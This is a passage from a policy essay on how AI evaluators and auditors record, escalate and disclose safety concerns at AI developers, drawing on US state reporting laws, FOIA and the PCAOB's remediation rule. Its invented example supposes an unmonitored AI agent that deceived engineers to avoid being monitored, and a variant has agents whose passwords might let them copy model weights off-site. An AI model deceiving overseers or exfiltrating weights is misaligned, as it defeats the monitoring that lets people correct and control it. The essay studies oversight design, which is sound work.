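The monitoring gap that the evaluator in the invented example found on 3 March is probably not a critical safety incident by itself. But suppose it is 2027 and both state acts apply to the developer. The evaluator investigates further and finds that one of the unmonitored agents, while doing ordinary research work, had deceived engineers about its activity so that they wouldn't start monitoring it. The evaluator and the developer's head of safety both conclude that this shows a materially increased catastrophic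 risk.

The manager offers to fix the problem within two weeks if the evaluator leaves it out of the audit record. The audit contract may allow the evaluator to accept, but the developer must still report the incident. If the head of safety concluded at 10 a.m. on 3 March that an incident had occurred, the New York report is due by 10 a.m. on 6 March and the California report by 18 March. Fixing the problem on 5 March would not cancel either duty, though the developer could include the fix in its reports.

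The two people can, however, affect whether anyone finds out. If they write nothing, the developer might later claim that it discovered the deception in June, and the state would struggle to prove otherwise. A dated private record would show when the reporting period began. If the audit contract allows it, the evaluator could also report the incident through the states' channels for the public, but neither act requires this. California must review developers' reports but only "may" review reports from the public.

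They also have some room to argue about the threshold, because "materially increased" is a matter of judgment. If they had honestly concluded that the deception was trivial, no state report would be due. An evaluator who wants to stay on good terms may be too ready to agree that the increase was immaterial. Their written reasons would let an official check that judgment. In the EU, the same deception might not count as a serious incident, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged.

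Although nobody had to report the original gap, it could still limit what the developer may say in public. Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Before 3 March, the developer might have claimed in good faith that its software monitored every agent. That claim would be much harder to defend once the evaluator had told the manager about the gap, even without writing anything down.

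### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the administration presented the accord on 29 September.

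The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to several in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

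A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything. The auditor might also start work a month before the company had settled the standards for the audit. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The listed commitments also leave open whether the auditors must write a report, who would receive it, and whether the company may edit it. An oral briefing to the board committee in January might satisfy the commitments.

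The accord could still be useful because six companies will soon be negotiating audit contracts at the same time, and evaluators could ask all of them for the same written terms. But if a company refuses, the accord gives the evaluator nothing to enforce.

The administration has also not published its framework for government review of frontier models, which Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described in August. Companies that release models for download didn't know whether they could submit them. The framework reportedly includes a 30-day review during which the government logs access to the model in detail, but outsiders who haven't seen the framework can't tell what reviewers must record about the risks they find. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish it, arguing that Congress needs full access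 while it drafts its own rules.

Congress has several proposals before it, but none has become law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys federal and state bills alongside executive and industry plans. No federal statute sets a general duty for AI evaluators to report their findings to the government or the public.

### When an official decides not to act

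Suppose the California attorney general learned of the deception in the example, called the developer and decided that a promise to do better was enough. Could someone who disagreed ask a court to intervene?

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the leading case for federal agencies, the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a particular case. Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions, and the agency had declined.

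The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide whether a violation occurred, whether it is likely to win, and whether the case is the best use of limited staff. It considered judges poorly placed to second-guess those choices. The Court also noted that an agency usually isn't coercing anyone when it refuses to act, and that when it does act, it gives a court something definite to review.

Congress can override this presumption with a statute that tells an agency when it must enforce, and a court can then hold the agency to it. The Court also left open whether judges could step in if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. A written policy of ignoring every monitoring failure would be easier to challenge on that ground than a hundred separate warnings given by phone, especially if nobody recorded the pattern.

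*Heckler* interprets a federal statute, so it doesn't directly govern state officials. But state courts also generally let an attorney general decide whether to sue. Someone might be able to compel California's Office of Emergency Services to review a developer's incident report, because SB 53 requires that review, but compelling the attorney general to seek a penalty would be much harder.

In the EU, a developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Companies that build on a developer's model can complain to the AI Office about a breach, but the AI Act doesn't guarantee that the Office will take formal action. A developer that is fined therefore has a clearer route to court than someone who thinks a developer should have been fined.

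An auditor's decision is even harder to challenge in court. *Heckler* concerns government agencies, and a private auditor usually has no public enforcement duty that a court could order it to perform. If METR decided not to press a concern, an outsider would normally need a separate legal claim, such as breach of contract, to bring the matter to court.

### What a records request can reach

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records that a federal agency has created or obtained and still controls. It exempts classified material, confidential business information, some internal deliberations and some law-enforcement files. A separate exemption covers bank examination reports, which helps explain why the findings about Silicon Valley Bank stayed secret until the Federal Reserve chose to release them.

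The act doesn't require an agency to write down a conversation in response to a request. A different law, the Federal Records Act, requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions, so an official who settles an important concern by phone may have a duty to make a note. If the official doesn't make one, a member of the public can't obtain it through a request.

California and New York exempt critical safety incident reports and summaries of internal risks from their public-records laws. The public instead gets a yearly report with anonymised totals. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. In a year with only two incidents, even a short description might identify the company, so the state may have to leave out what other developers most need to know. Officials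 can share the full reports with other parts of government, including the legislature in California.

EU institutions must also give access to documents they hold, with exceptions to protect commercial interests and investigations. In 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission over text messages between its president and the head of Pfizer, which *The New York Times* had requested. The Commission said it didn't have the messages, and the court found that it had not credibly explained why. An AI Office official who arranged a commitment by text message could face similar questions, but a spoken conversation would leave no message to request.

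A private auditor's files usually fall outside all of these laws. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private group's research data were not agency records because the government had never obtained them, even though it had funded the research and had a right to the data. By the same reasoning, METR's notes would not be subject to a federal records request, at least until METR handed them to an agency. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of a federal agency, so its notes on the same model would be open to a request, though the exemption for business information might well protect them. If the Center's staff only read METR's notes on a screen at METR's office and took no copy, the government might have no record of the finding except what they wrote down afterwards.

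## When should a concern be handled informally, and with what safeguards?

The reporting laws don't cover most of what an evaluator hears at a developer, so somebody usually has to choose how to handle a concern. Giving a warning without a penalty is often sensible, but leaving a hazard out of the record is much harder to justify.

### A test for each decision

Six facts matter most: how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how certain the evaluator is, how long a repair will take, how likely other developers are to have the same flaw, and how this developer has handled earlier concerns. Some matter more than others, depending on the decision.

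Whether to record a concern depends almost entirely on its severity. An evaluator can safely leave a fault unrecorded if never fixing it would cause only trivial harm. Anything more serious belongs at least in a private record. An evaluator who is unsure can mark the entry as tentative. If the developer fixes the fault the same day, the evaluator can close the entry then. A regulator should apply the same test, though it may also have a legal duty to keep records.

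Only a regulator can penalise a developer, and only for breaking a rule. An auditor looking at the same facts has to decide whether to escalate. A written warning is usually the better first step when the developer has a good record, can repair the fault quickly and has caused no lasting harm. A fine makes more sense if the developer ignored an earlier warning, hid the fault or knowingly risked irreversible harm. The regulator needs to be far more certain before issuing a fine than an evaluator does before making a note, because a mistaken fine is harder to reverse.

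Whether to publish depends mainly on how many other developers share the flaw and whether a description would help someone exploit it. If the flaw is probably common, other developers should hear about it early, through a confidential alert if the details are dangerous. Most reasons for secrecy no longer apply once somebody has tested the repair. If the developer misses its deadline, the public should normally be told at least that a concern has not been resolved on time. An auditor can disclose this only if its contract allows it, and a regulator only if confidentiality laws permit.

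The table applies the test to the monitoring gap in the invented example and to three variants. In the trivial case, a monitoring screen shows an old team name beside some agents, and an engineer corrects it while the evaluator watches. In the repeated failure, the developer has eventually closed the original gap, but in September the evaluator finds that the same team has launched new agents without monitoring. In the severe case, the unmonitored agents also hold passwords that may let them copy the model's weights to computers outside the company.

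| Case | Record | Auditor's response | Regulator's response | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong team name | Optional | Mention it to the engineer | None | None |
| Original gap | Private record with a deadline | Agree on a repair with the manager, then test it | Written warning | Alert other developers now, publish after the repair |
| Repeated failure | Private record linked to the March entry | Go to the board, and to a regulator if the contract allows | Fine if the developer broke a rule, otherwise a warning to the board | Report both lapses after the repair |
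| Access to the weights | Private record the same day, with few readers | Ask senior managers to stop the agents at once | Order the agents stopped if the law allows, consider a fine later | Wait until the danger has passed, then leave out the method |

On day fifteen of the original case, the software covers most of the missing agents and the rest are waiting for a migration. The evaluator should ask whether the developer can stop launching agents through the older system until the migration is finished. If it can, the danger is under control and a later deadline is reasonable. If it can't or won't, the evaluator should go to someone more senior than the manager.

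The September lapse may be no more dangerous than the original gap, but it suggests that the earlier repair connected one group of agents without fixing the cause.

The risk to the weights is urgent because nobody can recall a copy. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the passwords work, that is ample reason to stop the agents for an afternoon, but the chance is far too low to justify a fine or a public accusation.

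### Which approach gets more hazards fixed?

A simple model shows what the choice between these approaches depends on. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones at an AI company.

Suppose a developer's staff could tell an evaluator about ten hazards. If the evaluator writes nothing down, staff reveal 80 percent of the hazards and the developer fixes 70 percent of those, for a total of 5.6 fixes. If the evaluator publishes every finding, staff reveal only 50 percent, but the developer fixes 90 percent of those, for a total of 4.5.

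Published findings also reach four other developers. Each has a 30 percent chance of sharing a given flaw, and 60 percent of those with the flaw fix it. Each published finding therefore leads, on average, to 4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.72 fixes elsewhere, and five findings lead to 3.6.

Finally, suppose the evaluator keeps a private record and sends the other developers an alert that describes the flaw without naming the company. Staff reveal 75 percent of the hazards, the developer fixes 85 percent of those, and the alert works as well as publication would.

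| Handling | Hazards revealed | Fixed at this developer | Fixed elsewhere | Total fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten | 8 | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Private record, no alert | 7.5 | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Published findings | 5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Private record with anonymised alert | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 11.8 |

If only the audited developer counts, publishing the five findings produces 1.1 fewer fixes than handling them without a written record, or 0.22 fewer per finding. Publication therefore produces more fixes overall if each finding leads to more than 0.22 fixes at other developers. If 60 percent of affected developers still make the repair, each of the four other developers must have more than about a 9 percent chance of sharing the flaw. The chance might be lower for a fault in one company's unusual software, but probably not for a weakness in a widely used training method.

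Most of the private record's advantage comes from the alert. Without it, the private record produces only 0.8 more fixes than unwritten handling, and that difference disappears if the developer fixes 80 percent of unwritten concerns instead of 70. An evaluator that isn't allowed to send alerts can still justify keeping records, but it shouldn't expect records alone to produce many more fixes.

A busy competitor might also ignore an anonymous alert. A private record with an alert still leads to more fixes than publication if at least 20 percent of the affected developers act on it. But staff might fear a private record as much as a published one. If they revealed only 50 percent of the hazards under either system, publication would lead to 8.1 fixes and the private record to 7.9.

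Counting fixes treats every hazard as equally important, so weighting hazards by severity could also change the ranking. Staff might discuss nine minor faults on the record but mention the one that could kill people only in private. Unwritten handling could then be the safest choice even though it produced the fewest fixes. The count also ignores attacks that publication might make easier and any benefit to the public of being able to judge the developer.

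### Twelve months to fix a problem in private

A US accounting rule keeps some findings about audit firms private on condition that the firm addresses them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee the auditors of public companies. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and must by law publish a report each time.

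Part I of a PCAOB inspection report describes faults in particular audits and is public from the start. Part II criticizes the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises staff, and is private at first. If the firm doesn't address a criticism to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months, the Board makes it public, as PCAOB's *Remediation* explains. The Board also keeps a public list of firms that failed to meet this requirement.

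PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan* sets out most of the procedure:

1. The PCAOB issues its final report, which starts the 12 months.
2. The firm sends the PCAOB's head of inspections evidence of what it has changed.
3. Staff check whether the changes are meaningful, address the criticism, are well designed, are in use, and are working or likely to work.
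4. The head of inspections tells the firm whether they will recommend a favourable decision and, if not, why not.
5. The Board decides.

A firm that loses can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the decision. If the SEC doesn't object, the PCAOB publishes the original criticism.

The firm has to show "substantial, good-faith progress" within the year, but it doesn't have to finish the repair. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* describes publication as a judgment about the firm's effort and progress over those 12 months. This standard might suit an AI model's tendency to deceive its testers, which the developer may be able to reduce but not eliminate. It would be too lenient for the monitoring gap, because a developer that had connected 90 percent of the missing agents in good faith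 could keep the finding private while the rest still ran unmonitored.

A twelve-month deadline is also too long for AI. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release three before the deadline.

### Does the 12-month rule work?

The private criticisms contain information that outsiders would want. In *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies*, Aobdia studied the PCAOB's data on the largest audit firms and found that firms with more quality control deficiencies did worse audits. When the deficiencies were in how a firm was organised, its staff also spent more hours on each audit, with worse results.

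Firms seem to find a new problem much easier to fix than a recurring one. PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff paper that the Board has not approved, covers 34 firms. First-time criticisms were far more likely than repeated ones to end in a favourable decision. Firms did badly when they gave assurances without evidence or reran training that had already failed. At one firm, only two of the seven partners who were supposed to attend a course did so. An AI evaluator should likewise ask for evidence beyond a manager's assurance, and should expect a different kind of fix when a problem recurs.

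The approaching deadline may have some effect before anything becomes public. Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau (2018), in *No news is bad news*, studied the annually inspected firms from 2007 to 2015. After the first date on which the PCAOB could have published the criticisms, the firms' fees fell and the quality of their clients' financial reports improved. The researchers interpret the fall in fees as a loss of reputation. The PCAOB published the criticisms one to four years later than expected.

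Clients may already know what the private section contains. Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, found no sign that clients reacted when the PCAOB published it. Firms whose management was criticized had already lost market share between the end of the 12 months and publication, and those whose audit work was criticized had lost it even earlier, after Part I came out. The researchers worry that the delay leaves some people better informed than others. The same could happen in AI if a large corporate customer persuaded a developer to share its private findings while ordinary users heard nothing.

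Publication may matter more to small firms. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) used 158 records of published criticisms and linked the number of deficiencies disclosed to small firms' decisions to deregister from the PCAOB. Such departures may protect investors if the worst auditors leave, but they would be a serious problem in AI, which has few evaluators and developers.

None of these studies shows how firms would have behaved without the promise of secrecy, because the same rule applied to every firm in them. So although the rule is a tested procedure, nobody has shown that it gets more problems fixed than immediate publication would.

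### The rule in 2026

The PCAOB still uses the rule. On 1 September 2026, it published further parts of two inspection reports because quality-control problems had not been dealt with in time (PCAOB, 2026). A week earlier, it had posted staff papers on possible changes to inspection reports and remediation (PCAOB, 2026). The Board had not adopted any of these changes.

The private part of the reports could soon matter more. According to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, the chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on "a handful of audits in isolation" and more on firms' systems of quality control. The PCAOB keeps faults in those systems private at first, so the public might see fewer findings even if inspectors found just as many.

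Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reported that the SEC had given final approval to a new quality-control standard for audit firms, effective 15 December. The PCAOB's amendments require firms to keep their quality-control records for five years instead of seven.

Outsiders already find it hard to interpret the PCAOB's results. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, noted in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 20 percent of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2024, but only 8 percent in 2025. At Ernst & Young the figure fell from 28 to 5 percent. The firms may have improved, or the regulator may have become more lenient after the SEC replaced most of its board and cut its budget. Firms can challenge a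 draft report before publication, and the law keeps those challenges secret. Kramer suspects that the Board removed some findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

### Safeguards for a private record

An AI evaluator could write its own version of the 12-month rule into its contract, but it would first need a dated log. Each entry would resemble the private record of the monitoring gap, with a note on how the evaluator will test the repair. The developer should confirm receipt of each entry so that nobody can later deny knowing about the hazard. If the evaluator is wrong, it should add a correction and keep the original wording. Keeping a log takes little effort and the other safeguards depend on it, but it can't reveal a concern that the evaluator chose to leave out.

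The deadline should depend on the hazard. Two weeks may be enough to connect some logs, while retraining a model could take months. If the repair will be slow and the danger is serious, the developer should also have a deadline for a temporary measure, such as pausing the agents. Extensions are reasonable, but someone above the responsible manager should have to approve them in writing. The entry should stay open until somebody has tested the repair.

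Escalation works best if both sides agree on the steps before the evaluator finds a problem. In the invented example, the repair is due on 17 March. The contract might require an overdue entry to go to the head of safety on 18 March and to the board's committee on 31 March. If the gap were still open on 30 April, the evaluator could publish a short notice that a monitoring concern was overdue. With these steps agreed, the evaluator doesn't have to decide each time whether escalating is worth risking the relationship. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had no such timetable and kept adding findings while the bank's problems grew.

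A strict timetable could also tempt an evaluator to delay writing down a concern to spare a manager they like. Counting time from the day the evaluator first raised the concern and keeping the early steps mild would help. The evaluator should also be free to skip steps when the danger is urgent, as with the agents that might copy the model's weights.

A second reader can notice when an evaluator keeps granting extensions or describes serious gaps in oddly gentle language. The reader should be someone who doesn't work with the developer's staff every day, such as a colleague at the evaluator's head office. The developer's internal audit team could also fill this role. Gomez and colleagues explain that internal auditors report directly to the board and are meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information. Internal auditors could also keep checking a repair after the embedded evaluator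 has left. But they are the developer's employees unless it outsources the work, so an outside reader would be more independent.

Even in accounting, it is not settled how much outside checking is worthwhile. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reported a proposal to rescind a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls.

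Published counts let the public see whether private handling is working. An evaluator might report that it raised 40 concerns in a year and that the developer fixed 31 on time, fixed 5 late, and left 4 open, the oldest for 200 days. Readers would learn more if the evaluator also grouped the concerns by severity, because one unprotected set of model weights matters more than 30 missing labels.

Counts of findings are easy to misread, because an evaluator that looks harder will find more. They can also hide negotiation, as Kramer's doubts about the PCAOB show. The evaluator should therefore report how many draft findings it dropped or softened after hearing from the developer, and how many of those changes corrected a factual error.

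### Three proposals for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose the arrangement closest to the PCAOB's. Evaluators would publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. Companies could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation.

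An accrediting body that could inspect evaluators' logs would be a powerful second reader of private findings, and might notice that one evaluator never escalated anything. It would take time to set up, and the PCAOB's recent history suggests that political pressure could weaken it. Evaluators can adopt dated logs and deadlines without waiting for one.

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, consider a narrower kind of audit, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. They compare options for what the reviewer should disclose and how the findings should affect the company's decisions, and suggest minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. They acknowledge that reviews could create security risks, cost money and damage a company's reputation, but think practices from other industries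 can partly reduce these problems.

Failures are easier to identify in a compliance review because the company wrote the standard. If the company promised in its framework to monitor every internal agent, the reviewer can record a monitoring gap as a definite breach. If it promised only "appropriate monitoring", the manager can argue that the gap was acceptable.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and to report the results publicly. Suppose the developer claims that its monitoring would catch an agent trying to deceive the company. An evaluator who learned of the missing logs would have evidence against that claim, even if no law or company policy required complete monitoring. The gap would then be harder to dismiss as an administrative detail. Testing claims works less well for a hazard that bears on none of them, so the evaluator would still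 need somewhere to record unexpected findings.

The three proposals are fairly compatible. A developer could make specific claims, have evaluators test them, and let an outside body check the evaluators. For a concern like the monitoring gap, it would also help to agree in advance on a repair deadline and on who will be told if the developer misses it. Apollo describes its principles as a minimal starting point, so such terms could be added.

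### Leaks, lawsuits and silence

A log of unfixed hazards would be valuable to an attacker or a competitor, and confidential files do leak. KPMG obtained secret information from the PCAOB about which of its audits inspectors planned to examine. McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues found in *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss* that clients left KPMG at a higher rate after the scandal became public. An AI developer's staff might also want to know what evaluators plan to examine, so evaluators should protect their plans as carefully as their findings.

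Evaluators can also put less in the log. The entry on the monitoring gap has to identify the system well enough for someone to test the repair, but it doesn't need passwords or instructions for exploiting the gap. Evaluators can keep dangerous technical details in a separate file that fewer people can read. A leak of the log would still do some damage, and for a few extreme hazards an evaluator may reasonably keep the entry very short.

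Lawsuits are a realistic worry too. *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (University of Kansas, 2020) describes Nathan Lundstrom's research on published findings, but a court can also demand private ones. Congress reduced this risk for the PCAOB by making its inspection process privileged.

A legislature could give a similar privilege to an evaluator's log and end it if the developer missed a repair deadline. This would give the developer a legal reason to fix the hazard quickly rather than keep it off paper. People harmed by the hazard would find it harder to prove their case while the privilege lasted, so the law should protect only the log and let them question the developer's staff about what the staff knew.

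The most difficult objection is that staff will say less if they know the evaluator is taking notes. In the model, keeping a private record and alerting other developers still beats unwritten handling if staff reveal at least 36 percent of the hazards they would otherwise mention. Without the alert, the threshold rises to 66 percent, so the objection is much more serious for an evaluator that can't warn other developers.

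Explaining the rules before the conversation starts probably helps. The evaluator can promise to leave the engineer's name out of the notes but to write down any hazard that matters. An engineer who hears this may decide to say less, but won't feel tricked later.

Evaluators could also measure the effect of note-taking by taking anonymous notes in a random half of their interviews. In the other half, they would record details only of serious dangers and otherwise just count the hazards people mention. If people mentioned 80 hazards without notes and 75 with them, the objection would be weak. If they mentioned 80 without notes and 30 with them, evaluators would have to rethink how they keep records.
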